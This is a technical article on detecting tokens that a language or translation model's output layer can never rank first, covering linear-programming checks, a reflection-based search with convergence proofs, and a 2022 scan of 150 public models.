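Linear programming has been solvable in polynomial time since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, an early algorithm that is slow in practice. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, this guarantee still allowed the number of arithmetic operations to grow with the number of digits in the data, as well as with the number of constraints and unknowns. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a polynomial limit on operations that depends only on the number of constraints and unknowns, and its intermediate numbers must stay reasonably short.

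Whether such an algorithm exists was one of the best-known open questions in optimisation. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (October 2026) still listed it as open. According to the paper, Tardos solved important special cases in the 1980s, including programs whose constraint matrix contains only small whole numbers. The paper also describes families of programs on which no standard path-following interior-point method can be strongly polynomial.

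OpenAI answered the question a month later, on November 24, 2026, by publishing a strongly polynomial algorithm for every linear program (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). The algorithm is deterministic. Key parts of the proof are in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, have already adapted one of the algorithm's constructions to solve a class of games.

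In a second result from the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that any two corners of a many-sided shape are joined by a path whose number of edges is at most polynomial in the shape's dimension and number of sides. A simplex method that moves only along edges between exact corners therefore can't run in polynomial time on every linear program, whatever rule it uses to choose the next edge.

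Neither result changes how long it takes to check a vocabulary in practice. The check is slow because it involves tens of thousands of programs with tens of millions of coefficients. The dependence on digits matters little, since the weights of a trained model have only 16 or 32 bits each. Huiberts told Quanta Magazine that the simplex method "has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast" (*Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize*, 2025). She points out that the smallest counterexample has an astronomical number of dimensions and that real implementations don't follow the textbook walk. For example, they slightly shift the limits in the constraints, and she and her colleagues have shown that a version with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

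### Tolerance, box and encoder

Grivas and colleagues call the method exact, and mathematically it is, but the solver uses rounded arithmetic. By default, Gurobi accepts a constraint as satisfied even if x violates it by up to 10⁻⁶, a hundred times a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. A solver could therefore report a tiny positive r for a class that can only tie, or declare a program infeasible when the class has a very small region. These errors become a problem when the regions are tiny, as they are for some classifiers that assign several labels at once.

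If the solver calls a class argmaxable, one can check the result by computing the logits at the returned x. If it calls the class unargmaxable, one can check the multipliers, but this takes more care because rounding usually leaves a slight mismatch between the averaged vector and w_t. To remove the mismatch, one can take the rivals with positive weights and solve for the weights again in exact fractions. If none of the new weights is negative and the average bias is still at least b_t, the proof is complete. An outsider has no way to check a report of "infeasible" that comes without multipliers.

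A correct answer about a very small region may also be irrelevant to the deployed model. Near 100, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000008 apart, so a class that leads by 0.00000001 in exact arithmetic can tie or lose when the model computes its logits.

The box is an assumption about the range of the encoder's features. If the features can exceed 100, the program may report that a class is unargmaxable although the model can produce it, as with class 4 and its bias of −20. Grivas and colleagues checked the features of two models and found them within the limits. If the features stay well below 100, the program includes feature values that no input produces, so it may report that a class is argmaxable when the model can't produce it. An auditor can reduce both errors by measuring the range of each feature on sample texts and adding a margin, but other texts may still produce values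 outside the new limits.

Even a well-chosen box only roughly describes an encoder's outputs, because it allows every combination of feature values within its bounds, while a real encoder produces only some of them. For example, an encoder that scales every feature vector to length 1 could never produce a vector in the small region that a bias of 0.1 gives class 5, although the linear program correctly finds that the region exists.

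## A fast heuristic: reflecting across the boundary with the winning class

Grivas and colleagues run a quick search before the linear program that only looks for a feature vector for which the chosen class t wins. When t loses to some class i at the current vector x, the search reflects x across the hyperplane where t and i tie, which puts t ahead of i. They call the method Braid Reflect, after the braid arrangement, the set of hyperplanes on which two entries of a list are equal.

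### The algorithm

```
x = w_t
repeat up to 2,500 times:
    i = the class with the highest logit at x
    if i = t:  stop, because t is argmaxable
    w = w_t − w_i
    b = b_t − b_i
    x = x − 2 · (w·x + b) / ‖w‖² · w
label t "potentially unargmaxable"
```

The quantity w·x + b is t's lead over i, which is negative when i is winning. Dividing it by ‖w‖ gives the distance from x to the hyperplane, with a minus sign. Moving x that far along w puts it on the hyperplane, and moving it twice as far puts it at its mirror image on the other side. This reflection changes the sign of the lead but not its size, so if t trailed i by 1.36 before, it leads by 1.36 afterwards.

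The term b is the offset from the biases. Without it, the search would reflect x across a parallel hyperplane through the origin, where t and i tie only if their biases are equal.

A reflection puts t ahead of i but does not account for the other classes. It may leave t's logit below that of a third class, even one that t had already overtaken, so the search has to recompute the logits and try again.

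The search starts at x = w_t because the dot product of two vectors of fixed length is largest when they point the same way. Grivas and colleagues report that this start works well in practice. Without biases, it always works for a class whose weight vector is at least as long as every other (and not a duplicate), because no other vector can then have as large a dot product with w_t as w_t has with itself. Every token in the circle construction therefore wins before the first reflection, so a narrow region isn't necessarily hard to find. The search needs reflections only when w_t is shorter than some of its rivals, as it often is for rare words.

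### Three reflections for class 4

In the five-class example, classes 1, 2 and 3 win at their own weight vectors. Class 4 doesn't. At x = (1, 0.8) its logit is 1.64, while class 1 has 3. The difference vector w_4 − w_1 is (−2, 0.8), with squared length 4.64, so the first reflection adds 2 × 1.36 / 4.64 = 0.586 times this vector to x. The full run is:

| Reflections | x | Direction of x | Winning class | Angle from class 4's cone |
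|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.8) | 38.7° | 1 | 29.5° |
| 1 | (−0.172, 1.269) | 97.7° | 2 | 19.0° |
| 2 | (0.647, 1.105) | 59.6° | 1 | 8.6° |
| 3 | (0.293, 1.247) | 76.8° | 4 | inside |

At the last point the logits are 1.291 for class 4, 1.247 for class 2 and 0.880 for class 1.

Each reflection brings x closer to the cone by 10.5 degrees, the cone's width. A point 29.5 degrees below the lower edge lands 29.5 degrees above it, which is 19 degrees beyond the upper edge, because the upper edge is 10.5 degrees above the lower one. The next reflection, across the upper edge, works the same way in the other direction.

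The number of reflections is therefore the starting angle divided by the width, rounded up, so 29.5 / 10.5 gives 3. If the cone were a hundred times narrower, the search would need 282 reflections from the same start. With a limit of 2,500 reflections, the search would miss any cone narrower than about 0.012 degrees. The linear program can find much narrower cones.

### Class 5, with and without a bias

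For class 5, the search starts at (0.3, 0.2), where class 1 wins. The first reflection moves x to (−0.267, 0.242), where class 2 wins, and the second moves it to (−0.042, −0.358), where class 3 wins. The third moves it to (0.360, 0.013), where class 1 wins again.

The reflections continue until the budget runs out, because class 5 can at best tie for first place, and only at x = 0, which the search can't reach. Without biases, every hyperplane passes through the origin, so reflecting x across one doesn't change its length, and x stays at a distance of 0.361 from the origin.

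Biases move the hyperplanes off the origin, so a reflection can change the length of x. If class 5 has a bias of 0.1 and the other classes have none, three reflections shrink x from length 0.361 to 0.306, 0.113 and then 0.014. The final point, (0.009, −0.011), is inside the small region that the bias creates, and class 5 wins there with a logit of 0.100.

### The relaxation method

The search is a special case of the relaxation method, which is older than the perceptron and solves any system of linear inequalities. Agmon studied the method in 1954, as did Motzkin and Schoenberg (1954), in *The Relaxation Method for Linear Inequalities*. If x violates an inequality and q is the nearest point on that inequality's hyperplane, the next point is

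x + λ(q − x)

where λ is a step factor between 0 and 2. A factor of 1 projects x onto the hyperplane, and a factor of 2 reflects it.

Agmon had shown that with a factor strictly between 0 and 2, the points either reach a solution or converge to the boundary of the solution region. Motzkin and Schoenberg's main addition was to show that with a factor of exactly 2, the reflections always reach the region in a finite number of steps if it has an interior, meaning that it contains at least a small ball. They also showed that no smaller factor guarantees this.

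The theorem applies to every argmaxable class. If t scores higher than every other class at some x, it also does so at all points close enough to x, so the region where t wins contains a ball.

### Why the reflections must end

Suppose a ball of radius r with centre a fits inside the region of class t. Let δ be the distance from x to the hyperplane about to serve as the mirror, and h the distance from a to the same hyperplane. The point x is on the losing side and a on the winning side. If x′ is the mirror image of x, then

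‖x′ − a‖² = ‖x − a‖² − 4δh

so every reflection brings x closer to a. The step has length 2δ, and h is at least r because the whole ball lies on the winning side. The squared distance to a therefore falls by at least 2r times the length of the step. Since it can't fall below zero, the total length of all the steps is at most

‖w_t − a‖² / 2r

For class 4, a ball of radius 0.117 fits around the point (0.365, 1.228). The formula limits the path length to 2.50, and the three reflections in the table total 2.48.

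Now suppose the search never ends. A path of finite length with infinitely many steps must converge to a limit point. There are only n − 1 hyperplanes, so from some step onwards the search uses only those that it uses infinitely often. The steps across each of these become arbitrarily short, so x gets arbitrarily close to each one, and the limit point must lie on all of them.

But reflecting x across a hyperplane through the limit point leaves its distance from the limit point unchanged. From that step on, x would have to approach the limit point while staying at a fixed distance from it. That is possible only if the distance is zero, but then x would already lie on the hyperplane and t would no longer score below the winning class. So the search can't go on forever.

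Motzkin and Schoenberg obtain the limit point differently in their proof but reach the same contradiction. Their method reflects x across the hyperplane farthest from it, while reflection search uses the boundary with the highest-logit rival. *Convergence Rates for Greedy Kaczmarz Algorithms* (2016), on a related method for linear equations, calls these the maximum distance and maximum residual rules.

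The two rules can choose different hyperplanes. At the start of the search for class 5, class 1 has the highest logit, and its hyperplane is 0.284 away. Class 4 has a lower logit, but its hyperplane is farther away, at 0.358. The argument above holds for either rule, because it uses only the fact that t has a lower logit than the class whose hyperplane is used for the reflection. Motzkin and Schoenberg use the farthest-hyperplane rule only to show that the limit point lies on the boundary of the region, and the contradiction doesn't depend on this.

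The theorem treats a tie as a solution because its inequalities use "at least as high as". If x lands exactly on the boundary of t's region and the computer reports the other tied class as the winner, the next reflection does not move x and the search gets stuck. A tiny random shift of x would usually fix this.

When the region has no interior, the search can settle into a loop. The sixth class from earlier, for example, can tie with classes 1 and 4 along the line x2 = 2.5·x1 but never win alone. After ten reflections, x starts to alternate between two directions, 62.3 and 74.1 degrees, which are mirror images across that line. Motzkin and Schoenberg predict this behaviour for a region that has shrunk to a line in the plane. In exact arithmetic, returning to an earlier point proves that the class is unargmaxable, since the search would otherwise have ended. But the search may never return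 to an earlier point even if the class is unargmaxable, and a repeat in rounded arithmetic is not a proof.

### What the step limit means

The theorem guarantees that the search ends for every argmaxable class, but not that it ends within 2,500 steps. The limit on path length doesn't limit the number of steps, because the steps can be arbitrarily short. The limit also depends on r, which an auditor doesn't know.

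The standard convergence rate doesn't help either. De Loera, Haddock and Needell (2016), in *A Sampling Kaczmarz-Motzkin Algorithm for Linear Feasibility*, give a version of Agmon's result in which each step multiplies the squared distance to the region by at most

1 − (2λ − λ²) / L²

where L is a constant that depends on the inequalities. With λ = 1 this is less than 1, so the distance shrinks geometrically. With λ = 2 it equals 1, and the formula guarantees no progress at all. For the relaxation method in general, Basu, De Loera and Junod (2012), in *On Chubanov's method for Linear Programming*, cite examples on which the running time is exponential.

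In principle, one can modify the method to also detect when no solution exists, because a computer stores each weight as a fraction with a limited number of digits. De Loera and colleagues explain that if a system has no solution, every x violates some inequality by at least 2^(1−σ), where σ is roughly the number of bits needed to write the system down. If the search gets the largest violation below that threshold, a solution exists, and if it fails to do so for long enough, none does. Their version of the result requires a step factor below 2. The test would be useless here in any case, because σ is about 250 million for an output layer with 30,000 classes, 512 features and 16-bit weights.

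So the label "potentially unargmaxable" means only that the search reached its limit without finding a suitable input. In one translation model that Grivas examined, the search failed on 366 tokens that the linear program then showed to be argmaxable. The code that accompanies the paper, *Unargmaxable* (andreasgrv, 2022), lets the user choose the limit and has an example with a limit of 50. A lower limit sends more tokens to the linear program but doesn't change the final answers.

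A failed search contains some information beyond the label, although Braid Reflect discards it. Each reflection adds a positive multiple of w_t − w_i to x. If we add up these multiples for each rival and divide by their overall total, A, we get nonnegative weights on the rivals that sum to 1, like the weights in a certificate. With these weights, the average of the rivals' weight vectors differs from w_t by exactly (x − w_t)/A.

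Without biases, x keeps its length, so the difference is at most 2‖w_t‖/A, and A grows as the search continues. For class 5, eight reflections already give weights of 0.203, 0.494 and 0.303 on classes 1, 2 and 3, close to the exact certificate's 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The averaged vector differs from w_5 by about 0.01, so the score of class 5 can never exceed the highest score among the other classes by more than about 1% of the length of x.

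This is weaker than a proof that class 5 can't win, since a very narrow cone would pass the same test, but it quantifies how narrow the cone would have to be. It also suggests which rivals to include in the linear program first, because those with large weights are likely to appear in an exact certificate.

### The cost of a step

Almost all the work in a step goes into computing the logits, which takes one multiplication for each entry of W. With 30,000 classes and 512 features, that is about 15.4 million multiplications, compared with a couple of thousand for the reflection.

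A search that runs to the limit takes 2,500 times as many multiplications, or about 38 billion. An interior-point solver needs about 8 billion just to set up the system of equations for one of its steps on the same layer, and it usually takes a few dozen steps. Solving the linear program therefore takes only several times as much computation as a failed search, so most of the saving comes from tokens whose searches succeed early. Testing the starting points of all 30,000 tokens takes about 460 billion multiplications, about the same as 12 failed searches, and a graphics processor can do it as one large matrix product.

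The steps after the first could also take much less computation than they do in the published algorithm. If a reflection adds α(w_t − w_i) to x, the logits change by α(W w_t − W w_i). When the biases are zero, W w_t is the list of logits at the start. The search has to compute W w_i only once for each rival, and can reuse it whenever that rival wins again. When a search keeps returning to a few rivals, as the one for class 4 does, each repeated reflection then takes about 30,000 multiplications instead of 15.4 million. Rounding errors would slowly build up, so the search should recompute the logits from x before accepting a win.

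### Errors and the box

In principle, the search can err only by failing to find an input for a class that can win. According to the code's documentation, the quick search flags every unargmaxable class, but some of the classes it flags may be argmaxable.

Duplicate classes, which share a weight vector and bias, are an exception, as they are for the linear program. Many programs return the first of several tied classes as the argmax, so the search could falsely report success for the first of two duplicates in the vocabulary. For the later duplicate, the difference vector w is zero and the update divides by zero. Checking that t's lead over every rival is strictly positive would prevent the false success.

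The search also is not limited to the linear program's box. When class 4 has a bias of −20, its region lies outside the box, but the search still reaches it after 19 reflections, at about (82, 276). This point shows that some feature vector makes class 4 win, but not that one inside the box does. In such cases Grivas and colleagues discard the point and run the linear program, which has no solution here. For other classes, the region may extend into the box even though the search landed outside it.

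Without biases, one can simply shrink x until it fits in the box.

### Projection, partial reflection and the perceptron

A reflection carries x to the far side of the hyperplane, which can seem wasteful when a shorter step would already put t level with i. These are the results of four update rules for class 4, all starting from x = w_4:

| Update | Steps | Final x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (λ = 1) | 1 | (0.414, 1.034) | tie with class 1 |
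| Partial reflection (λ = 1.5) | 2 | (0.279, 1.120) | class 4 wins |
| Full reflection (λ = 2) | 3 | (0.293, 1.247) | class 4 wins |
| Perceptron | 15 | (1, 2.8) | class 4 wins |

Projection stops on the boundary, so it finds inputs where the chosen class only ties with another. A factor of 1.5 overshoots enough to get inside the cone and needs fewer steps than a full reflection. The difference is much larger for narrow cones. When the cone is a hundred times narrower, a factor of 1.5 needs 8 steps and a full reflection needs 282, because the partial reflection roughly halves the angle to the cone at each step, while the full reflection reduces it by a fixed amount.

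This loses the guarantee, because partial reflections shorten x when there are no biases, and x can shrink towards zero, where all classes tie. Motzkin and Schoenberg construct a wedge in the plane where this happens. The points alternate between two rays and converge to the tip without ever entering the wedge.

Requiring t to lead every rival by at least 1, instead of by any positive amount, restores the guarantee. Without biases, every argmaxable class can meet this requirement, because lengthening an x for which t wins increases all of t's leads. By Agmon's result, the points then either reach the smaller region that meets the requirement or converge to its boundary, where t also leads every rival by at least 1. Points close enough to that boundary already make t win, so the search succeeds after finitely many steps.

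The best factor for real output layers would need to be found by testing. In experiments by De Loera and colleagues, factors between 1.4 and 1.6 were fastest on random systems of inequalities, but a factor of 2 was fastest on systems whose rows were nearly parallel. In a search for one token, all the difference vectors contain the same w_t, so they are somewhat correlated, but less so when w_t is short. Grivas and colleagues used only full reflections.

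The perceptron, an early learning algorithm, is a close relative. Its update ignores the distance to the hyperplane and simply adds w_t − w_i to x. Harks (2026), in *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications*, reviews the classical result that the number of updates is finite whenever a solution exists. Unlike the argument for reflections, the standard proof also limits the number of updates. Suppose there are no biases, some direction u of length 1 gives t a lead of at least γ over every rival, and no difference vector is longer than R. Starting from x = 0, each update raises u·x by at least γ. It also raises the squared length of x by at most R², because t is not ahead of i at x and the added vector therefore makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with x. After k updates,

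kγ ≤ u·x ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ R√k,   so   k ≤ (R/γ)²

For class 4, γ is 0.126 and R is 2.69, which gives a limit of 452 updates. An auditor doesn't know γ in advance, but if 2,500 updates fail, the formula implies that γ is at most R/50. A cone a hundred times narrower has a limit about ten thousand times higher, so the guarantee is of little practical use for the hardest tokens.

For a class with no region, the perceptron's updates never end, but x stays within a fixed distance of the origin. Harks attributes this theorem to Block and Levin, and *Boundedness Theorems for the Relaxation Method* (2003) extends it to a broader family of relaxation steps and calculates how far from the origin x can get. Because x is bounded, the average of the first k updates approaches zero in proportion to 1/k. The fraction of updates that involve each rival therefore gives an approximate certificate, just as the multiples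 in a reflection search do.

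## A scan of 150 public models with both methods

In 2022 Grivas and colleagues ran both methods on 150 public models, 7 language models and 143 translation models, to find out whether unargmaxable tokens occur in models that people use. They tried reflection search on every token first, then moved on to the linear program if 2,500 steps produced no winning vector or one outside the box of ±100 per feature. The computing took three days, or about half an hour per model.

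A translation model also outputs one token at a time, so the same question applies to it. Here, "encoder" means everything before the model's last layer, including the part that translation researchers call the decoder.

The language models were two versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. The translation models came from the University of Helsinki, Facebook's research lab FAIR, the University of Edinburgh, and Bergamot, a project that builds models small enough to run in a web browser.

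| Group | Models | Features | Output biases | Tokens on which the search failed | Unargmaxable tokens | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 7 | 768 or 1,024 | all but GPT-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helsinki | 32 | 512 | yes | 1,060 | 584 | 13 |
| FAIR | 4 | 1,024 | no | 426 | 0 | 0 |
| Edinburgh | 82 | 500 or 512 | yes | at least 446 | 0 | 0 |
| Bergamot | 25 | 256, 512 or 1,024 | yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |

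The token counts are sums over models, so a token that can't rank first in either of two models counts twice. The Edinburgh figure is a minimum because the paper gives only upper limits for some of those models.

The language models were the easiest to check. Reflection search found a winning vector for every token, in fewer than 1.2 steps on average, so no token needed the linear program. The FAIR models have no biases, so their result holds whatever the size of the box.

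The figure of 13 models in 150 depends heavily on which models were in the sample. Edinburgh's models made up 82 of the 150 and cover only 11 translation directions, with several nearly identical models for each. Among the Helsinki models, the share is 13 in 32, or 41%.

### The affected models

The Helsinki models use one vocabulary for both languages, and a token from the source language doesn't need to appear in the translation. Grivas and colleagues therefore chose language pairs with different scripts to tell which tokens belonged to the target language. They also left out tokens that contain digits or punctuation, so the true count of unargmaxable tokens may be higher. Losing a number from a translation could do more harm than losing most of the tokens they did find.

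Sorting the results by target language gives an uneven picture:

| Translating into | Models | Models affected | Unargmaxable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4 | 398 |
| Russian | 7 | 3 | 95 |
| Greek | 5 | 4 | 88 |
| Arabic | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Hebrew | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Two models, Arabic to English with 184 unargmaxable tokens and Russian to English with 159, account for most of the English total. Of the two Japanese-to-English models scanned, one had two unargmaxable tokens and the other had none.

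Grivas and colleagues do not name a cause because the models differ in too many ways. But the Bergamot models rule out some simple explanations. They also have biases and share one set of token vectors between input and output, and some have 512 features, yet none has an unargmaxable token. The unargmaxable tokens suggest that noise in the Helsinki vocabularies plays a part.

### Noise, single characters and "erecti"

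Most of the unargmaxable tokens, 307 of them, are single characters. The paper gives inconsistent totals, first 427 different tokens and then 476, and Grivas repeats both in his thesis. Either could be right, because the per-model counts add up to 584 and the same token can be unargmaxable in several models. Single characters make up 72% of the smaller total and 64% of the larger.

Most of the others are the placeholder for unknown text or meaningless strings such as ќЌЌќ. Only two look like parts of words: "erecti", in the Bulgarian-to-English model, and "Предварительны", most of the Russian word for "preliminary", in the English-to-Russian model.

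Both tokens exist because of quirks in the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It produces "erecti" mainly from misspellings and rare word forms in clinical texts, such as "erecti0n" with a zero instead of an o. The Russian token comes from one capitalised occurrence and one unusual Unicode spelling. When the same letters appear in other words, the tokeniser cuts the text in different places.

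This is why greedy translation, which always picks the most probable token, is hardly affected. A model that can't write "erecti" can still assemble the word from other pieces, and being unable to reproduce a misspelling may even improve the output. Grivas and colleagues inferred this from the tokens themselves and didn't measure translation quality with and without them.

Translation systems also rarely decode greedily. They usually use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step. An unargmaxable token can still be the second most probable one, so it can enter a partial translation that becomes the final output. Grivas and colleagues left the effect on beam search for future work. Random sampling can also produce an unargmaxable token.

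### More failures than candidates

Three rows of the Helsinki results look impossible at first:

| Model | Search failed ("potentially unargmaxable") | Unargmaxable | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 40 | 184 | 144 |
| Russian to English | 90 | 159 | 69 |
| French to Russian | 34 | 43 | 9 |

The search failed on only 40 tokens, so the linear program couldn't have found 184 unargmaxable tokens if it had examined only those failures. The paper doesn't comment on this, but the box probably explains it. A token whose winning vector lies outside the box doesn't count as a failure, but the linear program can still classify it as unargmaxable, as it does for class 4 with a bias of −20.

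If this explanation is right, at least 222 of the 584 cases (38%) are tokens for which the search found a winning vector with some feature outside ±100. There may be more, since the other ten models could also contain such tokens without showing an excess. Rerunning the linear program with a larger box would test the explanation, because these tokens should then become argmaxable.

Whether they are unargmaxable in practice depends on how large the encoder's features get. Grivas and colleagues measured this for two of the 13 affected models, using 10 million sentence pairs for each. They fed each model the source sentence and the human translation, and recorded the smallest and largest feature at every output token:

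| Model | Smallest feature | Largest feature | Range of 99% of the minima | Range of 99% of the maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian to English | −57.47 | 58.87 | −37.5 to −9.4 | 12.1 to 40.3 |
| English to Russian | −95.4 | 94.4 | −41.6 to −9.9 | 10.9 to 36.4 |

No feature left the box, though the English-to-Russian model came close. These two models are the ones with the word-like tokens, so real activations give some support to the conclusions about "erecti" and "Предварительны". But neither is among the three models in which the box seems to matter most, and nobody has published the ranges for those.

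A box that is too large can make unargmaxable tokens appear argmaxable. Grivas and colleagues argue that the box only needs checking for models with unargmaxable tokens, but that is true only if the possible error is a box that is too small. In both measured models, the features usually stayed within about ±42. Shrinking the box can only add unargmaxable tokens, so with a tighter box the count might rise above 584, and some of the Edinburgh and Bergamot models might turn out to have unargmaxable tokens.

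A smaller error is that the Bergamot results list one Czech-to-English model twice. Either the scan covered 149 different models or one row has the wrong name. Both rows contain only zeros.

### How often the search fails on a reachable token

The scan also measures how reliable reflection search is on real weights. Reflection search failed on at least 1,937 tokens of the translation models. At most 362 of these can have been unargmaxable, even counting all 164 failures in the three odd rows along with the 198 unargmaxable tokens in the other ten affected models. So at least four in five failures were false alarms, and an auditor who ran only reflection search would have reported over 1,500 reachable tokens as suspect.

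Failures were still rare overall. If the vocabularies averaged 30,000 tokens, which is typical, the 143 translation models had about four million tokens in total, and the search failed on roughly one in 2,000 of them.

One Edinburgh model for Chinese to English accounts for 366 of the false alarms. Two models that differ from it only in the random seed used to set their initial weights had 8 and 3. No other Edinburgh model had more than 14. A developer therefore can't assume that a clean result for one training run will hold for another, even with the same data and design. Grivas makes the same point about fine-tuning, which changes the weights again.

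More features didn't make the search easier either. The FAIR models have 1,024 features, yet the search failed on 426 tokens, all of which were argmaxable. There were 184 failures for English to German, 173 for German to English, 64 for Russian to English and 5 for English to Russian.

Bergamot's small "student" models, trained to imitate larger "teacher" models, have as few as a quarter of the teachers' features. The search succeeded on every token of every student, usually in fewer than ten steps. It needed far more steps on the teachers and failed on five tokens. Grivas and colleagues found this surprising. They conclude that a good translation model doesn't have to be hard to check, but that training on the original data can sometimes make it hard to check, though they don't explain why.

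Rare tokens caused most of the difficulty. When Grivas and colleagues sorted each vocabulary by frequency, they found that rarer tokens generally took more steps, as one would expect if rare tokens have short weight vectors.

The exact method has been checked against Qhull, a separate program that computes convex hulls, but only on problems with fewer than ten features. The test uses random weights and is described in andreasgrv's documentation for the code. According to the documentation, the linear program should agree with Qhull on every class unless the input range is too large.

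### Why random weights rarely leave a token without a region

With many features, almost all random points are corners of their convex hull. If we ignore the biases and every entry of every weight vector is a random number between −1 and 1, then at x = w_t the logit of token t is the squared length of w_t, which is about d/3. The logit of any other token is a sum of d random products that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero, with a standard deviation of only about √d/3.

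The token's own logit therefore grows in proportion to d, while the best rival's grows only in proportion to √d. For 10,000 tokens this gives approximately:

| Features | Own logit at x = w_t | Highest of the rivals' logits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 33 | 13 |
| 512 | 171 | 29 |

With 10 features, a typical token does not get the highest score when the input is its own weight vector, although it may for other inputs. With 100 features, it gets the highest score for that vector by a wide margin, which proves that the classifier assigns a region of inputs to it.

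This agrees with the simulation by Grivas and colleagues, in which the threshold was about 30 features. With the largest numbers of features they tried, the search needed at most one step for most tokens. They also cite theoretical work by Donoho and Tanner, which implies that random weights with enough features almost never produce an unargmaxable class.

The 13 Helsinki models have 512 features, far more than 30, so their weights must differ from random weights in some way. One possible difference is the length of the weight vectors. With 30,000 tokens and 512 features, a token whose vector has a random direction but less than about 18% of the usual length would typically score lower than some other token when the input is its own weight vector. If the vector is short enough, it lies inside the hull. In the Helsinki models, a low bias can lower the token's score further.

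Trained vectors also aren't spread out evenly. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) found that the local dimension of token vectors, roughly the number of directions in which a token's neighbours spread out, varies widely within each of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. This makes random weights a poor model of trained ones, but it doesn't imply that tokens are unargmaxable. For example, points on a circle have a local dimension of only one, but every point is a corner.

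Basri and Jacobs extend the question from the single most probable token to the top m tokens and their probabilities. They support their result for random matrices with experiments on trained ones, and they question whether the bottleneck limits language models much. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities a trained matrix can specify. Some limit must exist because d features can set at most d differences between logits independently.

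These results make it less likely that a bottleneck harms common predictions, but they can't replace a scan. A trained matrix can fail even for m = 1 on some rare tokens, as happened in the Helsinki models.

### A conflicting result for GPT-2

The undated Alignment Forum post *a mechanistic explanation for solidgoldmagikarp like tokens* appears to contradict the clean result for GPT-2. It concerns glitch tokens, which are strings such as "externalTo" and "quickShip" that models have trouble repeating, probably because these strings never or almost never appeared in their training data.

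The post first lists the tokens that lose at their own weight vectors, which are exactly the tokens that need at least one reflection in reflection search. For the smallest GPT-2 model, 14 of these are printable. According to a linear program, 11 of the 14 can't win anywhere, but Grivas and colleagues had found a winning vector for every token of the same model.

Their evidence is stronger because they have winning vectors, while the post gives only a solver's report without multipliers. The post's author has since added a warning about an important bug and expects the number of tokens that can never win to fall. Grivas mentions that he and his colleagues checked some glitch tokens and found them argmaxable.

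The post's settings may also explain part of the gap. Its program limits each feature to ±1 and requires the token to lead by about 10⁻⁷, which is close to the rounding tolerance of many solvers. Without biases, a limit of ±100 makes every lead a hundred times larger, so a token could narrowly fail at ±1 and pass at ±100.

Including biases changes the post's results greatly. For GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the program rules out 4 of 33 printable tokens without a bias term and all 33 with one. But GPT-2's output layer has no bias. The term apparently comes from the software library, which merges the preceding normalisation step into the output layer. Such a bias has the form Wc for some fixed vector c, so it is equivalent to adding c to every feature vector. It shifts all the regions by the same amount and can't eliminate any of them, though it can move some outside a box as small as ±1.

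Godey and Artzi suggest why an encoder may not learn to produce a winning vector even when one exists. They studied the gradient, the signal used to adjust each part of a network during training. It has one number per token at the output, but only d numbers reach the encoder. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, they found that 95–99% of the gradient, measured by its length, was lost before reaching the encoder. So although every token in GPT-2 has a region, the model's encoder learned from a heavily compressed signal.

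### Newer models

There is no known comparable scan of current open-weight models. The newest language models in the 2022 scan date from around 2020. Grivas reports the same seven language models in his 2024 thesis, and the public code last changed in February 2023.

Computation isn't a serious obstacle. Testing each of Command-R's 256,000 tokens at its own weight vector takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a minute. If the model resembles GPT-2, this test would find inputs for nearly all of its tokens. The remaining tokens, which should be few, would need reflections and perhaps a large linear program.

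An auditor may not need the weights. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) points out that a model's outputs are enough to identify its unargmaxable tokens. If the auditor collects the logits for d prompts with linearly independent feature vectors and writes them as the columns of a matrix, row i is w_i multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix, which is the same for every token. This multiplication preserves weighted averages, so a token is inside the hull of the new vectors exactly when it was inside the hull of the old ones.

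The method can't reproduce the box because the original features remain unknown. It also requires the provider to reveal enough about the logits of every token. The same paper conjectures that the token vectors of language models generally lie near the surface of a sphere, because the vector lengths in the Pythia models are all small and roughly normally distributed. If so, current models should have few unargmaxable tokens, since there can't be any when all the vectors have exactly the same length.

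### Equal lengths and their price

A developer can prevent unargmaxable tokens by scaling all weight vectors to the same length and leaving out the biases. Provided no two vectors are identical, every token then scores highest when the input equals its own weight vector, as in the circle construction. Demeter and colleagues already mentioned this fix, and the code by andreasgrv tests it on 500 random classes with 10 features.

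In the five-class example, scaling every vector to length 1 gives class 5 a region 19.3 degrees wide. Class 1's region shrinks from 144.2 to 84.3 degrees because class 1 loses the advantage of its long vector.

An equal-length layer can't reproduce every arrangement of regions that an ordinary layer can because, as Grivas notes, some many-sided shapes have no version whose corners all lie on a sphere. It also can't use length to favour common tokens. Grivas didn't test how much accuracy a language or translation model loses with such a layer.

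The code also offers a fix that uses the biases. One choice that works is to set each bias to minus half the squared length of the token's vector:

```
b_i = −‖w_i‖² / 2
w_i·x + b_i = ‖x‖² / 2 − ‖x − w_i‖² / 2
```

The first term on the right is the same for every token, so the classifier chooses the token whose weight vector is nearest to x. Each token is therefore chosen when x equals its own weight vector, whatever the vectors' lengths. However, training can no longer adjust the biases freely, and if two tokens have nearly identical vectors, the boundary between them is still close to both.

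## Label sets and token rankings: the linear program at its limits

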